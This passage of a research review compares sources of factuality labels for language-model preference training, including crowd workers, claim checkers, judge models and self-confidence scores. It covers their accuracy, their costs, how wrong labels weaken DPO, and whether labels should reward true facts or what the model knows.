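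Llama-3-8B made the opposite error. With the second instruction, it accepted 65% of the hallucinated answers, although it had followed the rule correctly in simple trial cases.

A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on roughly 90% of them. The best judges therefore agree with the first person almost as often as another person does. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be the first person's errors, since the main labels came from that person alone.

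In these studies, a claim checker with a good procedure labels facts more accurately than an ordinary crowd worker, by a few points in the Apple study and about 12 in DeepMind's. Groups of practised raters come close to the checker's accuracy. A judge that works from memory can match crowd workers when the answer is in its memory, but is unreliable otherwise. None of these comparisons includes labels based on the confidence of the model being trained.

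### What wrong labels do to training

Two sources with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a model. Suppose each label has the same chance $e$ of being flipped, whatever the answers contain. For a pair in which $y_w$ really is the better answer, let $\Delta = s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l)$ be the gap that DPO tries to widen. The average loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(\Delta) - e\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

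and its slope is

$$\mathcal{L}'(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta) - (1-e)$$

At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero and the slope is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-2e)$, compared with $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for perfect labels. Random flips therefore multiply the push towards the better answer by $1-2e$ without changing its direction. The loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$, so the model still learns to prefer the better answer, but less strongly. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, this minimum is at about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% preference.

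More data can make up for the weaker push. Over $n$ labels, the useful part of the signal grows in proportion to $n(1-2e)$, while the random part grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Keeping the ratio between them constant requires about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as with a perfect source. The accuracies that Jain and colleagues measured give these figures:

| Source | Share of wrong labels | Remaining signal | Labels needed, relative to a perfect source |
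|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 24.9% | 50% | 4.0 times |
| AI with search | 12.3% | 75% | 1.8 times |
| AI and assisted crowd workers | 8.7% | 83% | 1.5 times |

If all the mistakes were random, a developer would need a little over twice as many labels from single crowd workers as from the AI. The number of labels needed rises steeply as the error rate $e$ approaches 50%, and at 40% it is already 25 times the number needed from a perfect source. These figures are only rough estimates because the calculation treats labels for single sentences as labels for pairs.

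Systematic mistakes depend on what an answer contains, and more data does not remove them. If a source of labels is wrong 20% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly, its labels keep 60% of their signal on every subject. But a source with the same average could be wrong 5% of the time on four fifths of the subjects and 80% of the time on the rest. Training would then push the model towards the worse answer on that last fifth, and doubling the data would make it learn those wrong preferences more firmly.

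Findeis and colleagues paired correct human solutions to hard programming problems with faulty ones by GPT-4. Model judges without tools chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, perhaps because they favoured the style of a related model. When the judges could run the code, they chose correctly over 70% of the time. This report has no comparable result for factual claims, but gaps in Wikipedia could also make labels wrong more often than right for claims about obscure people.

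GPT-5.4's labels under the first instruction were also systematically wrong. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra detail from answers judged under that instruction, the share of correct answers marked as hallucinated fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A model trained on such labels would learn to leave out true details, and its error rate might fall, which would make the loss easy to overlook.

Several judges can also make the same systematic mistakes. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judge models assessed whether medical answers expressed enough uncertainty. On a sample of 50 answers, all four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and combining more judges did not make the labels more valid. The clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), so part of the gap reflects a difference of opinion about how cautious an answer should be.

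A single accuracy figure is also less informative when a judge makes more mistakes on some kinds of data than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that treating a judge's labels as truth can bias results when the judge's reliability varies across the data. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) cites Landesberg's finding that a judge's overall agreement with people can poorly predict how well it picks the best of several answers. One likely reason is that overall agreement includes many easy comparisons, while the best few answers differ only slightly.

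There is little direct evidence on how wrong labels affect factual training. None of the studies cited here flips a known share of factual labels and measures how many errors the trained model then makes. Wu and colleagues succeeded with an error-prone factual reward model, which fits the calculation for random mistakes. The two ordinary DPO runs by Gu and colleagues are more worrying, because ANAH-v2's labels did much better than FActScore's only when ANAH-v2 also graded the answers. Much of what the model learned from ANAH-v2's labels may have been specific to how ANAH-v2 judges whether a sentence is correct.

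### A study that could settle the ranking

A fair test would take claims from a current model's answers and compare the labels each claim gets from crowd workers, paid experts with ample time, a judge model working from memory, a claim checker and the model's own confidence score. The claims should cover both obscure and famous subjects, and each should appear in both an assertive and a plain answer.

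Experts would then settle the disagreements without knowing which source had given which label. If two sources disagree on a quarter of claims, the study would need about 2,200 claims (roughly 550 disagreements) for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy. The experts would also have to check a sample of the claims on which every source agreed, both to find misconceptions that people and models share and to estimate each source's absolute accuracy.

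In the second half of the study, researchers would train copies of one model on each set of labels, using the same prompts, answers and training method. They would also train copies on the experts' labels with 10%, 20% and 30% flipped, once at random and once only on obscure subjects. People who had supplied none of the labels would then count the true and false claims in each model's answers. If the model trained on the claim checker's labels made more errors than one trained on equally accurate labels with random flips, the checker's mistakes would be more harmful than random ones.

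## What a correct label costs

Preference training needs thousands of labels, so their price matters as well as their accuracy. Published prices use different units, such as an hour of work, a comparison of two answers, or a million tokens (the pieces of words that companies count when they charge for language models). The table converts them to the price of checking one answer, usually a short biography. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the figures for the three claim checkers in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. One of the checkers, BAFE, is their own. The last three rows are estimates, which are explained below.

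| Source of the labels | Dollars per answer | Time per answer | Year of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance fact-checkers, FActScore study | 4 | About 9 minutes | 2023 |
| Freelance fact-checkers, shared-names study | 2 | 3–5 minutes | 2024 |
| SAFE | 0.49 | 28.7 minutes | 2025 |
| BAFE | 0.067 | 7.2 minutes | 2025 |
| FActScore, automatic version | 0.021 | 0.7 minutes | 2025 |
| Judge model, from memory | 0.03 | Not reported | 2023 |
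| The same judge prompt at a current price | 0.0003 | Not reported | 2026 |
| Self-confidence, 20 samples per claim | 0.01–0.04 | Not reported | 2026 |

### What people charge to check an answer

Min and colleagues paid freelance fact-checkers 15 to 25 dollars an hour. Each biography cost 4 dollars to check and contained 34 claims on average, so checking a claim cost about 12 cents. Tian and colleagues cite about nine minutes per biography, or 16 seconds per claim. The fact-checkers could work this fast because they checked against Wikipedia and received three biographies of the same person at once. Chiang and Lee paid about 10 cents per claim for similar work.

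Checking against the open web is slower. Crowd workers in the study by Jain and colleagues rated 25 sentences an hour without assistance. At that rate, a ChatGPT biography from the FActScore study, with about eight sentences, would take 19 minutes. Jain and colleagues do not state what they paid, but at 15 dollars an hour, the lowest rate in the FActScore study, checking the biography would cost 4.70 dollars. That is more than it would cost to have a specialist check it with the right page in front of them. However, the sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues came from answers to all kinds of questions, and some were probably much harder to check than a biography.

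Preference training lowers the cost per pair, because each answer needs only one check, however many pairs contain it. Tian and colleagues used ten biographies for each of 296 people, which gives 2,960 answers and up to 13,320 pairs. At 4 dollars an answer, fact-checkers would have charged 11,840 dollars for 444 hours of work, or 89 cents per pair if every pair were used. BAFE would have cost about 200 dollars, or 1.5 cents per pair.

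### Where a claim checker's money goes

SAFE is expensive because it processes each claim separately and runs five searches per claim by default. BAFE first compares a claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support the claim, BAFE then rewrites the claim to stand alone and runs a single Google search. That made BAFE over seven times cheaper than SAFE and four times faster. It also matched people's verdicts on 89.3% of 786 claims, compared with 84.5% for SAFE. Zhao and colleagues think that SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates and distracting snippets.

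Web search can make up most of the cost of checking a label, which limits the savings from cheaper models. In *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), a test of services that look for people with given skills or jobs, verifying the results of one query cost 86 cents, of which 75 went to web search and 11 to the language model. If the model cost a tenth as much and the price of search stayed the same, the total would fall only to about 76 cents.

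Larger savings must come from searching less. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to manage the whole check. It groups claims about the same subject, searches only for groups that contain a claim it cannot confidently judge, and keeps short notes for checking the whole group. One search could then settle both of Answer A's claims about Marie Curie's prizes. For two sets of test answers, the table gives each checker's average number of searches per answer and the share of unsupported claims it wrongly approved.

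| Checker | Searches per answer | Wrongly approved, first set | Wrongly approved, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55.5% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |

More searching did not improve accuracy here. Even the best checkers approved more than a third of the unsupported claims. A high overall agreement rate can hide these errors when most claims are true. Like FaStFact, EAVer skips the search when it is confident, so it may approve a misconception.

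### Judges and self-confidence at current prices

Lee and colleagues estimated that a preference label cost 6 cents from an AI and 67 cents from a person. They based the AI estimate on GPT-4's prices at the time, assuming an 830-token prompt, 61 tokens of reasoning, and two passes over each pair of answers, one in each order. They based the human estimate on Google Cloud's fee for classifying text, which depends on the number of words. Each label compares two answers, so the cost per answer is half as much. Neither estimate includes looking anything up.

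These figures are now out of date. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives list prices from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of 30 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same comparison costs 0.06 cents, about a ninetieth of the earlier estimate. The study's own costs were similar, at about 80 cents for two runs of a judge over 998 short answers.

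The price of a self-confidence score depends on the number of model calls. For a biography with 34 claims, FactTune needs one call to extract the claims, 34 to write the questions and 680 to answer them. If each question takes 150 tokens with its worked examples and each answer 10, the samples cost, in dollars,

$$34 \times 20 \times \frac{150 \times 0.30 + 10 \times 1.20}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.039$$

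The other calls add less than half a cent. Most of the cost comes from processing the same prompt 20 times. A developer whose software processes each prompt once and then draws all 20 answers would pay a little over one cent in total. The method from Chen and colleagues should cost even less, because it compares 30 answers to the same prompt with one another and takes its training pairs from those same answers.

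### From price per label to price per correct label

The simplest adjustment divides the price by the label accuracy. This barely changes the comparison, and it flatters bad sources: a coin toss is free and right half the time, so its correct labels would cost nothing. The earlier calculation for random mistakes gives a better measure. A source with accuracy $a$ needs about $1/(2a-1)^2$ times as many labels as a perfect source to give the same training signal, so a price $P$ becomes

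$$P_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{P}{(2a-1)^2}$$

| Source | Accuracy | Dollars per answer | Divided by accuracy | Adjusted for lost signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance fact-checkers | About 95% | 4.00 | 4.21 | 4.94 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | 0.493 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| FActScore, automatic version | 70.0% | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.13 |

The automatic version of FActScore costs less than a third as much as BAFE per answer, but slightly more once its mistakes are counted. Its disadvantage is probably larger than that, because it systematically rejects true claims that do not appear on the one Wikipedia page it checks.

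The 95% accuracy figure for fact-checkers is inferred from how often two of them agreed. They gave the same verdict on about 91% of claims, which implies 95% accuracy if they err independently and every disagreement is a mistake. Min and colleagues found a plain mistake in only 21% of the disagreements they examined, and most of the others were debatable, so the fact-checkers may well be more than 95% accurate. Even at 100% accuracy, they would cost 36 times as much as BAFE after the adjustment.

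No comparable accuracy figure exists for self-confidence labels. To match BAFE's adjusted price, they would have to be right about 81% of the time if they cost 4 cents an answer, or 68% if they cost a little over one cent. Cheaper models have probably lowered BAFE's price since 2025, which would raise both percentages.

Labels from a model that judges from memory are cheap. In the Apple study, GPT-4o with a simple prompt chose the more factual answer 63% of the time. At 0.06 cents a comparison, the price adjusted for these errors is still under one cent. Generating and training on the 15 times as many pairs needed to offset the errors would probably cost more than the labels.

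As models improve, each error costs more to find. About 43% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies were unsupported, so fact-checking at 12 cents a claim cost 28 cents per error found. At the 4.5% error rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 with browsing, it would cost about $2.70 per error.

### Why more votes buy little

A developer can try to improve cheap labels by collecting several per item. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 crowd ratings per sentence, and the majority vote reached 80.6% accuracy (84.7% in the appendix). Five independent raters would be expected to reach 90%, and three would reach 84%. Counting ties as "inaccurate" may explain part of the shortfall, but sentences that mislead most people could account for all of it. Suppose raters are right 88% of the time on four fifths of the sentences and 25% of the time on the rest. A single rater is then right 75%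 of the time overall, and a majority of five 81%. A majority of a thousand would be right 80% of the time, because it would be right on every ordinary sentence and wrong on every misleading one.

In the real study, going from one rating per sentence to 5.5 produced 5.5 more correct labels per 100 sentences. This took 450 extra ratings, so each additional correct label required 82 ratings, or more than three hours of work. For training, it is usually better to use those ratings on new sentences. By the formula for lost signal, single ratings on new sentences carry 3.7 times as much signal as the same number of ratings combined into majority votes, and would carry twice as much even if the raters' mistakes were independent. This assumes that more data still helps, which was not always the case when Yuan and colleagues added ranked biographies.

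Averaging repeated votes from one model can even make its labels worse. Lee and colleagues had their judge write 16 separate explanations for each pair of summaries and averaged the resulting preferences. This took 16 times as many model calls, and the judge's agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

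Human work goes further when a developer reserves it for items that a model probably gets wrong. This is called routing. If labelling an item costs $w$, people are right with probability $h$ on the selected items and the model with probability $c$, each additional correct label costs

$$\frac{w}{h - c}$$

The price rises steeply as the two accuracies approach each other. Where the model is more accurate, paying people makes the labels worse.

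Jain and colleagues did this with 280 of their 1,918 sentences. At 15 dollars an hour, the human ratings for those sentences cost about 920 dollars, compared with 6,280 dollars for the full set. The majority was right on 71.3% of the selected sentences and the AI on 60.5%, so each additional correct label cost about 30 dollars. The true figure is probably higher, since difficult sentences take longer than average.

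When raters saw the AI's search results and quotations, they completed only 14.8 ratings an hour, but their majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the selected sentences. Although each rating cost more, each additional correct label cost only about $23, perhaps partly because the raters had more practice.

A developer with a small budget may not need a majority vote. In the later round, with practised raters and no assistance, one human rating per selected sentence raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.7%. A majority vote over about 3.6 ratings per sentence raised it to 90.3%. At that round's average speed of 13 ratings an hour, each additional correct label cost about $8 with single ratings, and each one gained from the further ratings cost about $73.

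The AI's confidence score also costs money. Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times per sentence, for a total of 95,900 runs, and about a third of them failed a format check. At one cent a run, the total would be 959 dollars, slightly more than the cost of the human ratings that the score helped to save money on.

Routing can also start from suspicious labels instead of a confidence score. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair, then trained a reward model on those labels. If the reward model scored the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one, the label was probably wrong, and the method reversed it automatically. People labelled the next most doubtful pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these corrections and the labels that looked most reliable, and repeated the process.

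On two public datasets of ordinary preferences, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with only 6–7% of the human labels. By Lee and colleagues' estimates, people would charge 6,700 dollars to label 10,000 pairs. Having people label only 6.5% of those pairs would cost about 440 dollars. The AI labels would add 600 dollars at the old price or 6 dollars at the current one.

Using a reward model to find wrong labels may work less well for facts. A reward model can learn that people prefer complete summaries, which makes a label favoring an incomplete one easy to flag. But the fact that Curie died in 1934 can't be inferred from a general pattern, so a label with the wrong year might not stand out.

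### Costs missing from the price list

Lee and colleagues note that their estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labelling. Min and colleagues, for example, gave every worker a two-hour qualification test. If they paid the normal rate for it, they spent 30 to 50 dollars on each candidate before that person checked any biographies.

Reviewing the labels takes time as well. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports that 1,200 crowd labels cost 572 dollars, or 48 cents each. That doesn't include the researchers' own hours, though they reviewed the work and sent rejected items back to the crowd in about five rounds. They estimate that labelling with a language model is 100 to 1,000 times more cost-effective, and model prices have fallen since.

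Automatic checkers need audits too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that a checker run twice on the same answers produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A developer who compares a checker's verdicts from month to month must therefore first measure how much they vary by chance.

An audit needs a trusted test set, and its price depends on what the developer wants to measure. Measuring a checker's overall accuracy to within two percentage points takes about 900 claims if the accuracy is near 90%. With three fact-checkers per claim, each paid 12 cents a claim, the labels would cost about 320 dollars. Measuring the share of false claims that the checker misses costs far more. An estimate within five points takes roughly 370 false claims. If 4.5% of claims are false, people must check about 8,200 claims to find that many, for nearly 3,000 dollars.

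All these costs are much higher in subjects that need expert labelers. At an assumed 150 dollars an hour, nine minutes of a doctor's time costs 22.50 dollars, and checking a medical answer may mean searching the research literature instead of reading one Wikipedia page. The same test for missed errors would cost many times as much.

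## Whether labels should record what is true or what the model knows

The accuracy and cost figures so far depend on counting a label as correct if it matches the facts. Advocates of self-confidence scores can object that this is the wrong standard for training, because a model that states a true fact by luck will probably be wrong the next time it guesses.

An outside check, whether by people or a claim checker, agrees with a self-confidence score on most claims, since models are usually right about what they are sure of. The two disagree in the middle two rows of this table:

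| Kind of claim | Example | Outside check | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and known | Curie was born in Warsaw, which the model says every time | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| True but guessed | Curie died in 1934, one of several years the model gives | Rewarded | Penalised |
| False but firmly believed | Curie won the 1911 prize in Medicine, which the model says every time | Penalised | Rewarded |
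| False and guessed | Curie died in 1935, one of several years the model gives | Penalised | Penalised |

The third row shows the weakness of self-confidence that Tan and colleagues measured. The second row penalises a true statement, which seems odd. The argument for doing so is that the reward also affects what the model says about other people, whose dates it doesn't know either.

### How a model could learn to assert without knowing

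Suppose a developer trains a model on the years in which a thousand obscure chemists died. The model has no information that links most of the names to the years, so it learns the individual dates slowly. It can reduce its loss much faster by learning that the answer to such questions is a year, and which years are common. It will then state a plausible year when asked about another obscure chemist.

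Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this as an intelligent blind guess:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer for example $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $P$ is one probability distribution over answers that the model uses for every question. The best guess that ignores the question is a year if all the target answers are years, and "I don't know" if they are all "I don't know".

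To test this, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on three versions of the same trivia questions. The first version gave the correct answer to every question. The second replaced the answer with "I don't know" wherever the question was unfamiliar to the model. The third used "I don't know" equally often but assigned it without regard to familiarity. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version gave more wrong answers, and the model trained on the second said "I don't know" more often. The model trained on the third said it about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

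The first model was trained only on true answers, so true examples can evidently teach a model to guess. In a further test with multiple-choice questions, the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C. The trained model tended to answer B or C on unfamiliar test questions, which is hard to explain except as imitation of the training answers.

### Supervised training on new facts

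The best-known evidence that new facts can do harm comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first measured how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, knew the answer to each of a large set of questions based on Wikidata, a database of facts. They asked each question with ten different prompts and took the model's most likely answer as well as 16 random samples each time. This gave four grades of knowledge:

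- **Well known:** the most likely answer was right with every prompt.
- **Partly known:** it was right with some prompts.
- **Barely known:** it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- **Unknown:** no answer was ever right.

They then trained copies of the model, each on correct answers from a single grade, and tested them on other questions. The table gives accuracy after a short training run, which stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, and after a long run, which continued until the model had learned every example.

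| Training examples | All questions, short run | All questions, long run | Well-known facts, short run | Well-known facts, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Partly known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Barely known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After a long run on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. Its accuracy fell late in training because it learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. A short run on a mix of known and unknown facts did about as well as a short run without the unknown ones.

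When half the facts in a training set were unknown to the model, accuracy fell from 43.0% in the short run to 38.8% in the long run. Replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented this decline. Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8%, although the model answered fewer than three in five.

These results do not establish that the model learned to assert without knowing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the decline in a small Qwen model, whose accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points. They then taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so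 they should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts if the harm came from learning to assert without knowing. After a million facts, the realistic names had lowered accuracy on real cities by 39 points and the codes by no more than four.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones with similar names. When they mixed code fragments into the realistic names, the damage shrank as the names became less like those of real cities. They also found that penalizing the model for moving away from the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself cut the loss from 15 points to about two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

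Both explanations may be right, because they concern different errors. Kaplan and colleagues measured whether a model forgets what it knew, while Kang and colleagues measured what it says about things it never knew. A developer who trains on unfamiliar facts risks both errors. The risk of forgetting is smaller with ordinary training data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts ended only 2.6 points lower.

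### True text against familiar text

These experiments used short questions, but *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* extends the comparison to longer answers. The researchers used the model's own text, filtered by documents or by a probe as described earlier, as well as verified text from reference documents such as Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of correct claims in Mistral-7B's answers after supervised training.

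| Training text | Biographies | Plot summaries | Medical definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Verified text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Verified text, claims the probe accepted | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Model's own text, claims the documents supported | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own text, claims the probe accepted | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The two rows for verified text are the most informative, because all the claims in that text should be true. Leaving out the claims that the probe rejected raised accuracy by 7 to 30 points. For plot summaries, training on the full verified text lowered the accuracy of two other models, Llama-2 from 47.4% to 25.8% and Gemma from 28.7% to 21.4%.

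The researchers gave every version the same number of claims, so length does not explain the differences. Vagueness might explain some of them, because a model that imitates vague claims has fewer chances to be wrong. In the models' own biographies, claims that only the probe accepted were usually shorter and less detailed than claims that only the documents supported. Training on familiar text is also not always better. Mistral's medical definitions were more accurate after training on verified text (56.8%) than after training on claims chosen at random from its own text (41.1%).

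### Where the preferred answer comes from

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested both supervised examples and preference pairs. They had Llama-2-7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents in its prompt. The documents made the biographies more accurate. They then trained the model on each kind of text and tested it, without documents, on 183 other people.

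| Training | Share of claims supported | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with documents in the prompt | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised, text written from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised, text written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers from memory, labelled by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, text with documents preferred to text from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

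The more accurate text produced a slightly less accurate model with supervised training. The difference was far larger with DPO. In the last row, most of the labels were presumably right, since the preferred texts were more accurate on average, yet the model made 11 more wrong claims per biography than after supervised training on the same kind of text. It may have learned to imitate the detail of a well-sourced biography without having the sources. DPO also compares the model with a frozen copy, much like the remedy from Kaplan and colleagues, but this did not prevent the increase in errors.

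The preference pairs that worked also used an outside check, since FActScore does not measure the model's confidence. But those pairs differed in that the model had written both answers from memory. Preferring text that the model could not have written therefore seems much more dangerous than checking the model's own text against the facts.

Lin and colleagues used this finding to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as a general assistant. For factual prompts, they trained the model on its own text in the supervised stage and on its own answers, ranked by a claim checker, in the preference stage. In biographies, 47.9% of its claims were supported, compared with 42.3% after standard training, and a judge model rated the two assistants about equally helpful.

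*PretrainRL* (2026) makes the opposite choice, using the true answer as the preferred one and an answer sampled from the model as the rejected one. But it does so during pre-training, when models acquire most of their facts. The result from Lin and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about using such pairs after pre-training.

### Why lucky guesses do less harm in a model's own pairs

A model's own answers still contain lucky guesses, and an outside check rewards them. Suppose a model can guess the year of death correctly for 30% of obscure chemists. It writes two biographies of each chemist, identical except that only one gives the year. If the labels prefer the biography with the higher share of true claims, 30% of them favour the guess and 70% favour leaving the year out. The model can't tell its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, so over many chemists it should learn to leave the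 year out.

Labels that record only truth can therefore teach a model the limits of its knowledge. In this example, training on them favours stating any claim that is more than 50% likely to be true. FactTune's self-confidence score is stricter, because it averages the model's confidence across an answer's claims, so a claim raises the score only if the model is more confident in it than in the other claims on average. If the other claims average 0.8, adding one at 0.7 lowers the score.

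This protection depends on how the developer builds the training data. Suppose the model writes ten biographies of each chemist, five that leave the year out and five with independent guesses that each have a 30% chance of being right. At least one guess will be right for 83% of the chemists ($1 - 0.7^5$). Supervised training on the best biography would teach the model to state a year in 83% of cases, although only 30% of its guesses are right. DPO on the best and worst biographies would usually pair a right guess with a wrong one. Such a pair teaches the model which year is right for that chemist, but little about whether to state a year for anyone else. Training on every pair would restore the comparisons between guessing and leaving the year out.

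In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that outside checks on a model's own answers reduce guessing. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, using another model to compare each answer with web pages. An answer earned a reward of one if the pages contradicted nothing in it and zero otherwise, so "I don't know" also earned the reward. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When the researchers told the model to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training, so it had kept its knowledge and become more selective about when to answer. The biographies it wrote went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

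The same study tried supervised training and DPO on the model's own answers, using a claim checker to rank eight answers to each prompt. Supervised training on the best answer only lowered the share of wrong claims in biographies from 76.2% to 75.3%, while DPO lowered it to 66.9%. On PopQA, DPO reduced wrong answers by six points for this model and made almost no difference for a smaller one. Each DPO pair contained answers of similar length with very different scores, which probably excluded many comparisons between an answer that included a guess and one that left it out.

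Without such a limit on length, a model can learn to say too little, which is the opposite of learning to assert things it doesn't know. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes training a model with DPO on pairs made from ten of its own answers, scored by VeriScore. The preferred answers tended to be shorter because they lacked the false statements, and the trained model began to write much shorter answers.

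### Missing facts and failed recall

The table at the start of this section treats every claim as either known or guessed, but a model can have stored a fact that it often fails to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave the model the text of the Wikipedia article up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two asked for the fact in the usual direction ("Where was Marie Curie born?") and two in reverse ("Which physicist was born in Warsaw in 1867?"). To pass, a model had to get all four right in more than half of its attempts.

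The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. Obscurity affected recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles and 99.5% of those from the most-read. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% from the least-read articles and 84.6% from the most-read.

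This weakens the case for penalising every true claim in which a model has low confidence. If the model gives 1934 in only eight of 20 samples, it may be guessing, or it may have stored the date but fail to retrieve it reliably. A self-confidence score discourages the claim in both cases. An outside check rewards it, which could make a stored fact easier to recall. The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues supports this. Training on partly known facts raised accuracy on other partly known facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on well-known ones, and barely lowered accuracy on well-known facts. A developer who kept only the claims in which a model had the most confidence would lose this benefit.

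Calderon and colleagues used a strict test of recall. Their facts came from an encyclopedia that every developer trains on, so models have probably stored a smaller share of what appears in company records or specialist journals. Smaller models also store less. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had failed to store 85% of the facts and the largest 23%. Most of the evidence that unfamiliar text does harm comes from small models, for which far more text is truly unfamiliar.

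### Using truth to teach a model what it knows

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of label if the model can learn to predict the outside check. *Only Say What You Know* describes a method of this kind, called calibration-aware generation, for models that reason before they answer:

1. **Check.** VeriScore searches the web for evidence on each step of the model's reasoning.
2. **Mark.** Each step gets a label, such as "reliable" or "unreliable", according to the share of its claims that the evidence supports.
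3. **Edit.** GPT-5 rewrites the final answer, dropping or toning down whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new.
4. **Train.** The model learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the edited answer by itself.

After training, the model might write in its reasoning that Curie was born in Warsaw and mark this as reliable, then write that she died in 1935 and mark that as unreliable. Its answer would give only the birthplace. A lucky guess still gets a "reliable" label in the training data, but similar guesses get "unreliable" when they are wrong, so the model should learn how reliable such guesses are overall.

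Averaged over five tests, Llama-3.1-8B's $F_1$ score, as defined earlier, rose from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with 68.0 after reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward. Qwen3-14B's rose from 67.5 to 73.1, compared with 69.2 after reinforcement learning. VeriScore produced both the labels and the test scores, so some of the gain may be specific to that checker.

The labels appear to make a difference. Without them, training on the edited answers alone brought Llama to 67.8 and Qwen to 69.7. Switching some labels from "unreliable" to "reliable" while the trained model was writing made its answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter. A drawback of the method is that the final answers of three Qwen models shrank by 56% to 63%.

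This is supervised training, but the model writes the reasoning and the editing adds almost no information. In a check of 1,000 edited answers, 96% contained only information from the original reasoning and answer. The method therefore avoids most of the danger that Lin and colleagues found in text from outside the model.

### What each side would have to show

There is strong evidence for matching training text to a model's knowledge in supervised examples. For preference pairs sampled from the model itself, advocates of knowledge-based labels have yet to show that rewarding lucky guesses does harm. They could test this by training two copies of a model on the same pairs, with labels that differ only where a true but guessed claim decides which answer is preferred. One copy would learn to prefer the answer with the guess, and the other would learn to prefer the answer without it. The second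 copy would have to make clearly fewer false claims about unfamiliar people, without losing so many true claims that its answers became less useful. Advocates would also have to show that this gain outweighs the harm from rewarding false claims that the model firmly believes.

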